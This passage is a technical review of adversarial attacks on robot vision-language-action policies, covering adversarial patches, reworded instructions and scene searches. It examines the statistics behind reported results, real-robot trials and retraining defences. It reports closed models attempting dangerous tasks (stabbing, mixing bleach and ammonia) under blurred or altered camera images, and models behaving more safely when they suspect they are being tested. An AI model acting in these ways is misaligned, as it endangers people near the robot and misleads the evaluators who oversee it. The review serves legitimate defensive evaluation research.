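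Q-DEG requires the victim to succeed at least once, which rules out impossible scenes but also possible ones that the victim is too weak to solve. Zhao and colleagues also tried sampling scenes evenly across the permitted range. Among 800 such scenes, they found an average of 179 usable ones for $\pi_{0.5}$, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for $\pi_0$-FAST. The range was the same for all three, so many of the scenes that $\pi_0$-FAST could never solve were probably possible. A stronger policy or a human operator would provide a better test of whether a scene is possible than the victim does.

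### Clustered failures

Falsification is as prone as a trained attacker to finding similar failures repeatedly, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Failure-only CMA-ES did much the same in Zhao and colleagues' comparison.

An archive helps, but its effect depends on the size of its cells. Q-DEG's grid has 10,000 cells, and 800 scenes can occupy at most 8% of them. A scene loses points for repetition only if it falls into the same cell as an earlier one, so two nearly identical scenes in neighbouring cells both get full credit. If the budget covers all ten tasks, each task gets only 80 scenes, which are very few for learning the 325 entries of $C$.

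Counting the causes of failure is more informative than counting failing scenes. To find the cause in a given scene, the tester can reset one group of parameters (camera, light, colours or objects) to its standard values, leaving the others unchanged, and run four rollouts for each group. If the robot succeeds only when the camera is reset, the camera is the cause. This takes 16 rollouts per scene, so it is practical for a sample of the archive. Some failures will occur only when two groups are changed together, so resetting either one will fix them.

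### Simulator artefacts

A simulator can place two objects partly inside each other, and the physics engine then throws them apart when the rollout begins. This makes the robot fail in a way that could not happen on a real table. RedVLA's scene generator lets the objects settle under gravity before the robot moves, and rejects scenes in which two of them overlap by more than 5 mm or press together with more than 50 newtons. Any scene search needs such a check, because an optimiser will select these impossible scenes as readily as scenes that expose a real weakness.

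Errors in the picture are harder to catch. Eva-VLA models light as brightness that fades with distance from a centre. The formula has no term for objects that block the light, so on its own it produces a bright spot without shadows, although the paper describes it as casting them. Tests with this light may therefore produce failures that a real lamp would not cause, and miss failures caused by a real shadow across the bowl.

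The tester can check each remaining failure by shifting every object in the scene by a millimetre or two and running it again. A failure that disappears would be hard for an attacker to reproduce and unlikely to recur by accident. The tester can then rebuild on a real table a few of the scenes that still fail, choosing them at random from the archive rather than for how dramatic they look.

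## Judging whether a reported attack result holds up

Papers usually summarize an attack with a single percentage. A reader can often calculate from the paper's tables, in a few minutes, how much of that percentage the attack caused and how much chance could have changed it. These calculations sometimes reverse the published ranking of attacks or tasks.

### Controls

In tests by Han and colleagues, OpenVLA failed 86.0% of LIBERO rollouts under DURA, the query-based patch attack, compared with 39.5% with an ordinary picture and 23.5% with no patch. Of the 86.0 points, 23.5 are failures that would have happened anyway, 16.0 come from having any picture there, and 46.5 come from optimising the picture. The last figure measures the attack, and it varies a lot between suites.

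| Suite | No patch | Ordinary patch | DURA | Added by optimisation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3% | 27% | 100% | 73 |
| Object | 11.6% | 38% | 96% | 58 |
| Goal | 20.8% | 26% | 68% | 42 |
| Long | 46.3% | 67% | 80% | 13 |

The 80% failure rate on Long is only about 13 points above the 67% that an ordinary picture causes. On Object and Long, DURA's pixel-search baseline caused fewer failures than the ordinary picture. DURA's result against $\pi_0$-FAST is stronger, because the ordinary picture caused a failure rate of 20.8% and optimisation raised it by 79.2 points, to 100%.

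A control is only useful if it ran under the same conditions as the attack, and the no-patch figures for OpenVLA may not have. Han and colleagues describe 100 trials per suite, which can only produce whole percentages, so the 15.3% figure must come from somewhere else. The 23.5% average also exactly matches the failure rate implied by the published 76.5% success rate that Lu and colleagues quote for OpenVLA. Han and colleagues most likely took these figures from earlier work. If their time limit or simulator settings differed from those used in that work, the 16 points for "any picture" could be wrong. The 46.5 points are more reliable, because the results for the ordinary picture are whole percentages and probably come from their own runs.

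A tester should try several ordinary pictures and report the range of results, because any one of them may be unusually distracting.

### Sample size

Wu and colleagues tested SABER, their trained instruction editor, on three tasks per suite with five episodes each, or 15 rollouts per policy in each suite. A single rollout therefore changes the success rate by 6.7 points, and many of the differences in their main table are this small. On Spatial, success fell by one rollout for four of the six policies and by two for the others. The average drop there of 8.9 points is eight rollouts out of 90.

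A confidence interval shows how much such a figure could owe to chance. For a share $\hat{p}$ measured in $n$ independent rollouts, the Wilson interval runs between

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for 95\% confidence.}$$

The Wilson interval works better than the textbook formula $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$ for small samples and for success rates near 0% or 100%. After 0 successes in 10 trials, for example, the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the robot's true success rate is exactly 0%. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%.

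Over all four suites, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 58 of 60 rollouts without the attack and 48 of 60 with it. The interval for 48 out of 60 is 68% to 88%, and the interval for the 16.7-point drop is roughly 5 to 29 points. SABER therefore very probably harms $\pi_{0.5}$, but the data are consistent with either a mild or a severe attack.

Sixty rollouts per attacker are too few to support the claim that training improved SABER's attack. GPT-5 mini lowered success by 14.5 points, and SABER lowered it by only 2.2 points more. The interval for that difference runs from SABER being about 12 points behind to 16 points ahead. Showing that a lead of this size is real would take around 5,000 rollouts per attacker.

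The 14.5-point drop also doesn't fit the stated 60 rollouts. It lowers the success rate from 96.7% to 82.2%, which would be 49.3 successful rollouts. The attacker trained without supervised examples left a success rate of 88.0%, or 52.8 rollouts. Neither is a whole number, so Wu and colleagues must have used a different number of rollouts for these comparisons or averaged in a way they don't explain. Anyone can quickly check a reported percentage this way by multiplying it by the stated number of trials.

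Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat all 60 rollouts as independent. The rollouts came from 12 tasks with five episodes each, and an edited instruction that makes the robot fail once will probably do so again in the next episode of the same task. If the correlation between episodes of a task is 0.5, the 60 rollouts carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the interval for $\pi_{0.5}$ widens to 58% to 92%. Adding policies helps only partly. The average drop of 20.6 points over six policies rests on 360 attacked rollouts, which would normally be enough to estimate it to within about five points, but all six policies faced the same 12 tasks, and the striking result on Goal comes from only three tasks.

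Patch attacks have an equivalent problem, because hundreds of rollouts may all test the same patch. If each rollout counts as one observation, the interval is about 41 to 52 for DURA's 46.5 points and 1 to 25 for the 13 points on Long alone. But these intervals describe only the patches that Han and colleagues tested, and a second run of the search could produce a better or worse one. In a white-box test of patch size, they repeated the search with three random seeds, and the results varied most for patches covering 2% to 3% of the image. To judge the method, a tester should build several patches and treat each one as a single observation.

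### Rankings that depend on the measure

"Attack success rate" can mean either the failure rate under attack or the drop in success, and which suite looks most vulnerable can depend on which measure is used. The next table gives both for DURA's attack on OpenVLA and SABER's attack on $\pi_0$.

| Attack | Failure rate, Goal | Failure rate, Long | Drop in success, Goal (points) | Drop in success, Long (points) |
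|---|---|---|---|---|
| DURA on OpenVLA | 68.0% | 80.0% | 47.2 | 33.7 |
| SABER on $\pi_0$ | 46.7% | 60.0% | 46.7 | 26.7 |

Both attacks reduced the success rate more on Goal than on Long. Failure rates under attack were still higher on Long because they include baseline failures, which would have happened without an attack.

The published "attack success rates" for Goal are 68.0% for DURA and 46.7% for SABER, but measured the same way, the two attacks are half a percentage point apart. SABER's figure comes from only 15 rollouts, so that difference is too small to separate them. This doesn't show that the attacks are equally good, because they changed different inputs of different policies and had very different budgets. DURA scored 204,800 candidate patches on the policy it attacked, while SABER had no exposure to $\pi_0$ before the test and submitted one edited instruction per rollout.

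The query budget can change which of two attacks ranks higher, even when both use the same kind of access. For example, DURA's large lead over the pixel search shrinks to less than ten points at 128 queries per update. An operator who limits customers to a few thousand queries would have little reason to fear one more than the other. Papers should report results at several budgets, as Han and colleagues did here, and readers should use the result whose budget is closest to the number of queries a real attacker could make.

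Giving the attacker several attempts and counting the best one inflates results further. If the robot fails a share $p$ of rollouts, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

OpenVLA fails 23.5% of the time without any attack, so an "attack" that changed nothing would succeed in 93% of cases if the tester allowed ten attempts and counted any failure as a success. For $\pi_{0.5}$, which fails 3.3% of the time, it would succeed in 29%.

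In RedVLA, a search that places hazardous objects in the robot's path, the ranking of policies depends on how unsafe events are counted. Counting events at any point during the search, $\pi_{0.5}$ was the most dangerous of six policies and $\pi_0$ was second. In a single replay of each final scene, OpenVLA-OFT was the most dangerous, and the two $\pi$ models dropped to fourth and fifth. The count over the whole search fairly measures whether a persistent attacker would eventually succeed, but it needs a control with the same number of attempts and no attack.

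### What "physical" means

The results for DURA on OpenVLA are split into a half labelled "simulated" and a half labelled "physical", but every rollout in both halves ran in LIBERO, a simulation benchmark. The black-box attack's average failure rate of 79.3% in the "physical" half is therefore not a real-robot result. The labels refer to the model that Han and colleagues used to build the patch. For the "physical" patches, it was an OpenVLA model trained on BridgeData V2, a collection of real-robot recordings. The results with no patch and with an ordinary picture are identical in the two halves, which suggests that the test environment did not change.

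The 79.3% is still useful as a measure of transfer. The attacker queried one OpenVLA model and then used the patch on others fine-tuned for LIBERO, which is a weaker form of access than the one behind the 86.0%. An ordinary picture gave a failure rate of 39.5%, so optimisation added 39.8 points, a good result for patches not tuned on the victim models. The gain was again uneven. It was 70 points on Spatial, but on Long the failure rate was 74% with the patch and 67% with an ordinary picture, a difference that chance could easily produce in 100 rollouts.

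Lu and colleagues use "physical" in the same way in their paper on UPA-RFAS, the patch attack built for transfer. Their "physical victim settings" have the same victims as the other half of their main table, with the same success rates when no patch is in view. Only the surrogate differs, and the "physical" one is again the OpenVLA model trained on BridgeData V2. The 40.25% success rate they report "under the physical environment" is a LIBERO result. Their abstract also mentions physical executions, but the success rates in their main comparison and ablations all come from simulated rollouts.

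A paper that claims a real-world attack should name the robot, describe how the researchers printed and placed the patch, and state the number of trials. If any of these is missing, "physical" probably refers to something other than a test on a real robot.

### Trials on real robots

Han and colleagues also printed a patch and tested it on a Franka arm with one fixed camera. The task was to put a slice of bread into a basket, which the arm completed without the patch. The arm stopped when they put the patch in view, carried on when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. They also report a patch that made the arm move forward by mistake.

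The demonstration shows that a printed DURA patch can stall a real Franka arm. Switching the patch in and out is better evidence than a single failed attempt, because a robot that had got stuck for another reason would be unlikely to recover just as the patch was removed. But the demonstration covers one task, and Han and colleagues don't report the number of trials, so it can't be used to estimate how often the patch would stall the arm. They also don't describe testing the arm with an ordinary printed picture, although an ordinary picture caused many failures in simulation.

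Srikanth and colleagues reported how many trials they ran. They trained OpenVLA-OFT on 50 demonstrations per task with a Kinova arm and built a simulated copy of the setup. In the simulation, they ran Q-DIG, their method for finding instructions that make the policy fail, and then tried some of the instructions it found on the real arm. The table shows the results for pushing a Coke can, with 95% intervals added.

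| Instruction | Simulation | Real arm | Interval for the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10/10 | 9/10 | 60–98% |
| Rewording 1 | 4/10 | 0/10 | 0–28% |
| Rewording 2 | 7/10 | 8/10 | 49–94% |
| Rewording 3 | 4/10 | 5/10 | 24–76% |
| Rewording 4 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 72–100% |

The first rewording had a real effect. If it made no difference, a split as extreme as 9 successes out of 10 against 0 out of 10 would occur about once in 8,400 experiments. Among these four attacks, this is the best evidence from counted trials that an instruction found without access to the weights can stop a real robot. The largest drop among the other three rewordings, from nine successes to five, could be chance (p = 0.14), and the remaining two did no visible harm.

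The simulation predicted the real results fairly well. The robot succeeded in 35 of 50 simulated attempts and 32 of 50 real ones, and the rewordings that did worst in simulation also did worst on the arm. With the first rewording, the robot succeeded in 4 of 10 simulated attempts and 0 of 10 real ones, which suggests that the simulation might understate the problem, but ten trials each are too few to establish that. Five instructions for one task are also weak evidence that the simulator is reliable in general. Srikanth and colleagues planned to test a second task, pushing a sponge, but their tables give counts only for the can. The paper doesn't include the rewordings, so readers can't judge from it whether the first one still clearly asks the robot to push the can.

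Wu and colleagues tested SABER only in simulation, and they name this as a limitation.

The largest counted trial of a printed patch comes from *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper about a defence. It reports 100 trials per condition on a PiPER arm, with random starting positions, random trial order and varying camera views. Average success fell from 72.0% to 23.0% when the patch was in view, and success on the stacking task fell to 14.0%. The intervals for the two averages are 63% to 80% and 16% to 32%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. Testing an ordinary printed picture in the same place would show how much of the 49-point drop is due to the patch's pattern. The patch works by capturing the policy's attention, and designing such a patch usually requires access to the model's internals. The result therefore shows that a printed patch can sharply reduce a real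 robot's success rate, but not that an attacker without that access could make one.

### Closed models

DURA, SABER, Q-DIG and UPA-RFAS all attack open models. The researchers could have downloaded the weights but chose not to use them. This is a sound way to study what a restricted attacker can do, but the results may not hold for a commercial policy. Its developer may have trained it on more varied instructions, and may filter inputs, limit queries or replace the model without notice.

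The most similar tests on closed models use a different kind of controller, a general-purpose model. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now operate a robot arm directly, choosing each movement from camera images without any training on that robot. These tests measure whether the model refuses a dangerous task, so a robot that doesn't do what the user wants has behaved well, whereas in the LIBERO studies the task is harmless and the same outcome means the attack succeeded. LIBERO's success check wouldn't distinguish a refusal from a dropped bowl, because it would record both as failures.

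Robocurve, a group that evaluates AI models on real robot arms, ran the largest of these tests, RoboSpoof, in November 2026. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes 900 trials with five closed models on a two-armed robot. The five tasks included stabbing an object that was in fact a baby doll and mixing bleach with ammonia. The instructions stayed the same throughout, and only the camera images changed.

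With clear images, the models attempted the dangerous task in 81 of 300 trials. When Robocurve blurred the images, the models attempted it in 263 of 300. When Robocurve altered the images to make the task look harmless, for instance by replacing a doll with an apple, the models attempted it in 291 of 300.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon was an exception to the average. It attempted 45% of the dangerous tasks with blurred images and 85% with altered ones. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, each model had 60 per condition, so Gemini attempted 27 and 51. Subtracting those from the totals leaves the other four models with 236 attempts out of 240 with blurred images and 240 out of 240 with altered ones.

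The altered images produced the highest figure, but they are weaker evidence of a fault in the models than the blurred images. A model that is shown an apple and accepts an instruction to cut it has responded correctly to its input. An attacker would also need control of the camera feed. The blurred images are more worrying because dirt on a lens could have the same effect, and because the models proceeded even though the images didn't show what they were handling.

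Both figures measure attempts rather than completed harm. A separate AI model judged whether each trial counted as an attempt, and nobody checked where the objects ended up. These models often fail to complete what they attempt. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was tested on five ordinary real-world tasks, five times each, with no attack and no examples to learn from. It succeeded in only 10 of the 25 trials (40%), and five of those successes were simple pick-and-place. If an attack on this model is reported with a 60% "failure rate", the attack may have had no effect. The model can complete some harmful tasks, however. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed all five it was given on a real arm, including pouring water over a memory module. Each task was tried only once, so the paper presents the result as proof that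 the risk exists and does not estimate a rate.

Models can have low refusal rates without being attacked. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave six closed models openly or subtly dangerous tasks on a real robot, with unaltered images. The models had refused 72% of the same requests in text. When they controlled the gripper's position, they refused 18% of 612 trials, and two of OpenAI's models refused none of 201. The models often didn't recognise the hazard. Some read the labels on the bleach and the ammonia correctly and still tried to pour both into one cup.

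These are the controls for any claim that an attack defeats a robot's safety training, and they need the same scrutiny as an ordinary patch. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an earlier release of the same benchmark recorded 22 refusals in 300 trials. Twenty of the 22 came from one model refusing one task, so the 7% average describes almost none of the individual cases. Accidents can also look like successful attacks. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulated runs with no attacker, in scenarios designed to expose such failures. The models often misunderstood their surroundings.

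Closed models can also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026) follows models from chat to control of a simulated robot. When a model's written reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation, 29% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 38% when it didn't. Most of the episodes that mentioned one came from a single model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the gap also appears within that model (24% against 39%) and within two others. The gap may have other causes, but if awareness of the test explains it, laboratory tests make these models look somewhat safer than they are.

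*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) provides the closest evidence on ordinary task failure in closed models. It changes one thing at a time, such as the wording, lighting or camera position, and compares each model's score with its own score on the unchanged tasks. Degraded images lowered scores the most, by 0.77 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.32 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.26 for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.20 for Claude Opus 5.5, which still scored 0.76. New wording lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by 0.13, the smallest of its five drops.

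Nobody searched for the most damaging wording or image in that study, so a determined attacker could probably do more harm. None of these studies ran an optimised attack to make a closed model fail a harmless task. They suggest, however, that the same change in input can make a model more willing to attempt dangerous tasks and less able to complete tasks. Poor images made GPT-6.1 Sol attempt nearly every dangerous task in Robocurve's trials and made it much worse at the tasks it attempted here. A tester of a closed system should therefore record refusals, failed attempts and completed tasks separately, and run a harmless version of each dangerous task under the same conditions. Without the harmless version, the tester could mistake a robot that has become too clumsy to do damage for one that has become safer.

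## Retraining the policy on the failures found

A search gives the tester a set of instructions, scenes or patches that make the policy fail. A developer who has the weights can train on that set, but a failure shows only what the robot did wrong, and training needs an example of what it should have done. Developers can get that example from three sources: the demonstrations they already have, the policy's occasional successes, and the features that the visual encoder computes when no patch is in view.

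### New instructions for old demonstrations

A reworded instruction asks for the same movement as before, so Srikanth and colleagues keep the recorded movements and change only the text. For each task, they proceed as follows:

1. Take ten new instructions, choose eight at random for training and hold back two.
2. Divide the task's 50 demonstrations into nine groups of five or six. One group keeps the original instruction, and each of the others gets one of the eight new ones.
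3. Fine-tune the policy on the relabelled demonstrations, for 20,000 steps with GR00T N1.6 and 10,000 with the other two policies.

The validity rule is even more important during retraining than during testing. An instruction that no longer describes the task wastes only a few test rollouts, but training on it teaches the policy a wrong meaning. For example, if the Embodied Red Teaming (ERT) instruction to open a drawer were paired with demonstrations of pushing something into the drawer, a policy trained on them would learn to push when a user says "open".

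Srikanth and colleagues retrained each policy three times, once on plain rephrasings, once on ERT's instructions and once on instructions from their own search method, Q-DIG. They then ran 50 rollouts of each held-back instruction on LIBERO's Goal suite. The table gives the success rates.

| Policy | Retrained on | Original wording | Unseen rephrasings | Unseen ERT | Unseen Q-DIG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
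| OpenVLA-OFT | nothing | 97.4% | 90.3% | 66.2% | 63.9% | 76.9% |
| | rephrasings | 62.2% | 63.4% | 53.3% | 47.6% | 55.8% |
| | ERT | 94.6% | 90.8% | 91.1% | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| | Q-DIG | 93.8% | 84.7% | 66.9% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | nothing | 96.8% | 90.7% | 62.3% | 67.5% | 76.8% |
| | rephrasings | 96.8% | 96.0% | 72.7% | 71.9% | 82.6% |
| | ERT | 96.4% | 95.9% | 69.6% | 74.8% | 82.4% |
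| | Q-DIG | 96.4% | 95.7% | 70.8% | 73.4% | 82.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | nothing | 77.0% | 28.2% | 18.1% | 33.7% | 33.9% |
| | rephrasings | 51.6% | 44.4% | 36.1% | 42.4% | 42.5% |
| | ERT | 46.6% | 30.1% | 41.9% | 33.6% | 36.8% |
| | Q-DIG | 64.8% | 47.7% | 37.6% | 55.1% | 49.4% |

Retraining on Q-DIG's instructions raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on unseen Q-DIG instructions by 25 percentage points, to 88.9%. The average across five different splits was 87.1%, so the gain doesn't depend on a lucky choice of held-out instructions. But the retrained policy gained less than a point on ERT's instructions and lost almost six points on plain rephrasings. Retraining on ERT's instructions improved success on both Q-DIG's and ERT's instructions and gave a higher average, 87.3% compared with 82.1% for retraining on Q-DIG's.

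The ranking changes with the policy. For GR00T, Q-DIG's instructions gave the best average and ERT's the worst of the three. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the three sources ended within 0.3 points of each other, so a developer could have skipped the search and asked a language model for rephrasings. (The search would still have been needed to discover that $\pi_{0.5}$ fails about a third of the time on adversarial wording. After retraining it still fails on more than a quarter.)

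Retraining on plain rephrasings cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with the original wording from 97.4% to 62.2%. Srikanth and colleagues suspect that the policy overfitted to irrelevant quirks of the text because the rephrasings were not chosen to match its weaknesses. This explanation doesn't fit well with the other results. The training data included the original wording, so overfitting to the training text should have preserved performance on it, and the same kind of data worked as well as any other for $\pi_{0.5}$. The training run may instead have gone wrong, though the five Q-DIG runs varied by only a few points. Repeating the run with a different random seed would help distinguish between these explanations.

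The averages match the table only if the original wording counts for one seventh of the total and each of the three adversarial columns for two sevenths. Real users may use the original wording much more often than one time in seven. After training on Q-DIG's instructions, GR00T lost 12.2 points on the original wording and gained about 20 on the rest. Retraining therefore makes this policy worse overall if more than about 62% of commands use the original wording.

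In SimplerEnv, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 37.0% of unseen adversarial instructions before retraining. Retraining on plain rephrasings raised this to 60.5%, on ERT's instructions to 54.3%, and on Q-DIG's to 52.2%. Srikanth and colleagues point out that Q-DIG comes first, with 63.6%, without the task of opening the top drawer, which the policy already confused with similar tasks before retraining. But this leaves out the worst result of the policy retrained on Q-DIG's instructions. If the five tasks count equally, the figures imply that it opened the drawer in only about 7% of attempts, compared with 57% for the policy retrained on plain rephrasings.

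In a small test on a real Kinova arm, retraining clearly helped with one rewording of "push the coke can". The arm failed all ten attempts before retraining and succeeded in seven of ten afterward. Chance alone would produce a difference that extreme about once in 320 experiments. With a second rewording, successes rose from eight to nine, which is too small a change to show whether retraining had an effect.

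Srikanth and colleagues give the wording of both instructions on their project page. The first asks the robot to "meticulously exert force" on the can. A robot could also obey this by pressing down on the can, so part of what the policy learned may be what these testers meant by force. Neither instruction was in the training data, but another rewording from the same search also calls the can a "beverage container" and asks for "some force". If the policy was trained on that rewording, it had already seen most of the unusual words.

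### Learning from the policy's own successes

Relabelling cannot help when the scene has changed, because the old movements no longer fit. Q-DEG, the scene search by Zhao and colleagues, therefore saves the rollouts in which the policy coped:

1. Keep the scenes in which the policy failed at least once in four rollouts but not every time, and set a fifth of them aside for testing.
2. In each remaining scene, keep the shortest successful rollout and discard the others. Several different solutions to one scene would give the policy conflicting actions to copy.
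3. Add 10% of the original training data for the standard tasks, to limit forgetting.
4. Fine-tune the policy for 10,000 steps to reproduce the recorded actions, changing only added LoRA weights.

Training on successful rollouts requires no human demonstrations and shows the policy movements that were not in its training data. But the policy learns nothing from scenes it never solved. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future work could also use the failures, by training the policy to prefer successful rollouts to failed ones. LIBERO's success check also ignores collisions, so the shortest success may be one in which the arm took a shortcut and knocked something over. A developer should filter out such rollouts before training.

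The next table gives success rates on the Spatial suite before and after retraining on Q-DEG's scenes. The last three rows are for scenes that no policy in the table was trained on.

| Test scenes | $\pi_0$-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.8% → 89.6% | 96.2% → 93.8% | 98.4% → 95.6% |
| From random variation | 29.2% → 48.7% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 77.4% → 88.1% |
| From failure-only search | 27.9% → 29.8% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 55.0% → 58.0% |
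| From Q-DEG | 54.8% → 56.1% | 47.2% → 69.1% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

Retraining $\pi_{0.5}$ on Q-DEG's scenes produced the largest gain, from 38.0% to 81.8% on held-out Q-DEG scenes. The same retrained policy gained only three points on scenes from the failure-only search, which varies the same 25 parameters. Retraining $\pi_{0.5}$ on the failure-only scenes instead brought it to 69.2% on held-out failure-only scenes and 70.5% on Q-DEG's. Averaged over all four test sets, the two retrained versions scored nearly the same, at 80.9% for Q-DEG and 79.1% for failure-only search.

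Q-DEG's advantage is much clearer for OpenVLA-OFT. After training on Q-DEG's scenes, that policy succeeded in 75.8% of rollouts in the failure-only scenes, compared with 48.3% for the version trained on failure-only scenes. The greater variety of Q-DEG's scenes seems to have helped.

Retraining hardly helped $\pi_0$-FAST. Its 1.3-point gain on Q-DEG's scenes could easily be chance, even if the held-out set was as large as the search budget allowed (160 scenes with four rollouts each). It improved substantially only under random variation, and it lost 7.2 points on the standard tasks. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference between the policies. Training on its own successes may have added little because $\pi_0$-FAST already solved its Q-DEG scenes more than half the time.

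Zhao and colleagues also tried a simple alternative to Q-DEG, retraining $\pi_{0.5}$ on its successes in scenes drawn evenly from the permitted range. The policy's average over the four test sets rose from 67.2% to 75.7%, more than half of the gain that Q-DEG achieved. The weaker policies had too few successes in such scenes to learn from.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the repair carries over from simulation to a real Kinova arm. They trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on 40 simulated demonstrations for each of two bowl tasks, ran each search for 832 simulated rollouts, and retrained on the successes. They trained the comparison policy for the same extra 10,000 steps on the original demonstrations, so longer training can't explain a difference. The simulated comparisons in both papers lack this control. They ran 20 real trials of each policy per task, alternating between policies so that a change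 in lighting, for example, would affect both.

They report that the policy retrained with Q-DEG outperformed the others. They say the other policies kept moving to the same wrong places, such as an empty spot beside the bowl, as if they had memorised positions. The test is limited because a trial counted as a success once the gripper was around the rim of the right bowl, even if it didn't lift the bowl, and because 20 trials can detect only large gains. If one policy succeeded in 10 of 20 trials, another would need 17 successes for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The trials measure how well the policies transfer to ordinary real scenes, not how well they handle adversarial ones.

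### Hardening the visual encoder

Against patches, a developer needs neither demonstrations nor successful rollouts. The policy works when no patch is in view, so the encoder's output for the clean image can serve as the correct answer for the patched one. Xu and colleagues train the encoder in this way, with patches from their own attack, EDPA:

1. Store a frozen copy $E_0$ of the original encoder.
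2. Paste the current patch into a batch of camera images, and take one EDPA step to make the patch more disruptive.
3. Adjust the trainable encoder $E$ to reduce the loss below, and return to step 2.
4. Every 1,000 iterations, replace the patch with random noise, so that the encoder meets many patches instead of adapting to one.

With $v$ for a clean image and $v'$ for the same image with the patch, the loss is

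$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert E(v) - E_0(v)\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert E(v') - E_0(v)\rVert^2.$$

The first term keeps the features of clean images where they were, and the second pulls the features of patched images towards those of clean images. The language model and the part that produces actions are unchanged, because the new encoder is supposed to give them the same input as the old one.

The table shows OpenVLA's average failure rate over the four LIBERO suites. UPA and UADA are the older patches that target actions. The last row comes from *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, whose AGSD patch captures attention and also disturbs the image features.

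| Patch in view | Original encoder | Hardened encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| EDPA | 100.0% | 65.8% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| AGSD | 100.0% | 96.6% |

Hardening removed almost all the harm from random noise, so the repaired policy should cope better with an unfamiliar sticker on the table. Hardening helped much less against deliberate attacks. The policy still failed about two thirds of rollouts under EDPA, with failure rates ranging from 39.4% on Spatial to 91.2% on Long. Some protection extended to patches that the encoder had not trained on. The improvement was slightly larger against UPA than against EDPA, but there was almost no improvement against AGSD.

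After retraining, the average failure rate measured on clean images rose by 1.5 points. Failures rose by 3.8 points on Spatial and 5.3 on Object, but fell by 4.1 on Goal. The fall on Goal may not be real, because the original policy's failure rate there was 26.9% in this study and 20.8% in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*. With that paper's clean results as the baseline, the average increase is about 3.5 points.

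A developer with several policies may not have to harden each one separately. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, calculated how hardening changed the weights of one policy's encoder and added that difference to another policy's encoder. They hardened OpenVLA-OFT models for Spatial and Object and added the weight changes to the Goal model, which had succeeded in 22.2% of rollouts with EDPA patches on both cameras. The change from Spatial alone raised its success rate to 87.2%.

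Averaging the two changes did worse, with 76.6% success. The changes point in almost unrelated directions, so their average is about a quarter shorter than either change typically is. Scaling the average up to the mean length of the two changes raised success to 95.4%, close to the 96.2% from hardening the Goal model directly. Doubling the average instead reduced success to 74.2% under attack and 86.4% without a patch. The transferred change also leaves the same gap in protection. When the hardening used EDPA, the OpenVLA model that received the change still failed nearly every rollout under AGSD.

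The method also helped in four tasks on a real PiPER arm running $\pi_0$, with 100 trials per condition. A printed EDPA patch cut average success from 68.0% to 20.3%. Direct hardening raised it to 48.5%, and changes transferred from other tasks raised it to 45.8%.

### Which failures to use, and how much old data to keep

Q-DIG and Q-DEG both favor failures that happen only some of the time. Q-DEG must do this because it needs a successful attempt to copy. For instructions it is optional, because the correct movement is already recorded, and ERT's reliably damaging instructions were the better training data for OpenVLA-OFT. A developer could therefore include instructions that always cause failure, if a person has confirmed their meaning. No source of instructions was best for all three policies, so mixing sources seems sensible, but neither paper tested a mixture.

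Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, choose failures by how much the policy learned from earlier ones. Their method, RALLY, applies to robots controlled by a program that a language model has written, not to VLA models. A second language model reads the program and proposes scenes that might break it. If the program's success rate in a scene was $s_0$ before the repair and $s_{\text{end}}$ two rounds later, the proposal earns

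$$U = (1 - s_0)\max(0,\; s_{\text{end}} - s_0).$$

This rule gives no reward for a scene that the program already handled, or for an impossible scene, because no repair improves performance on it. Unlike Q-DEG's rule, it can reward a scene that the current policy never solves but could learn to solve.

The three recipes differ in how much they protect old abilities. Relabelling keeps the original wording for one ninth of the demonstrations, Q-DEG adds a tenth of the old training data, and Xu and colleagues give clean images half the weight in the loss. None of these papers reports results for other proportions. The best evidence that the protection matters comes from *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, whose defence, SARF, also retrains only the encoder. Removing the term that ties the new features to the old ones raised OpenVLA's no-patch failure rate on Spatial from 14.4% to 31.6%.

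The choice of failures also affects how much the policy forgets. Zhao and colleagues used the same retraining recipe for the scenes from all three methods. Success of $\pi_0$-FAST on the standard tasks fell to 89.6% after retraining on scenes from Q-DEG, 82.6% on those from failure-only search and 68.6% on those from random variation. Q-DEG also caused the least forgetting in $\pi_{0.5}$, but not in OpenVLA-OFT, where success fell a point less with random variation.

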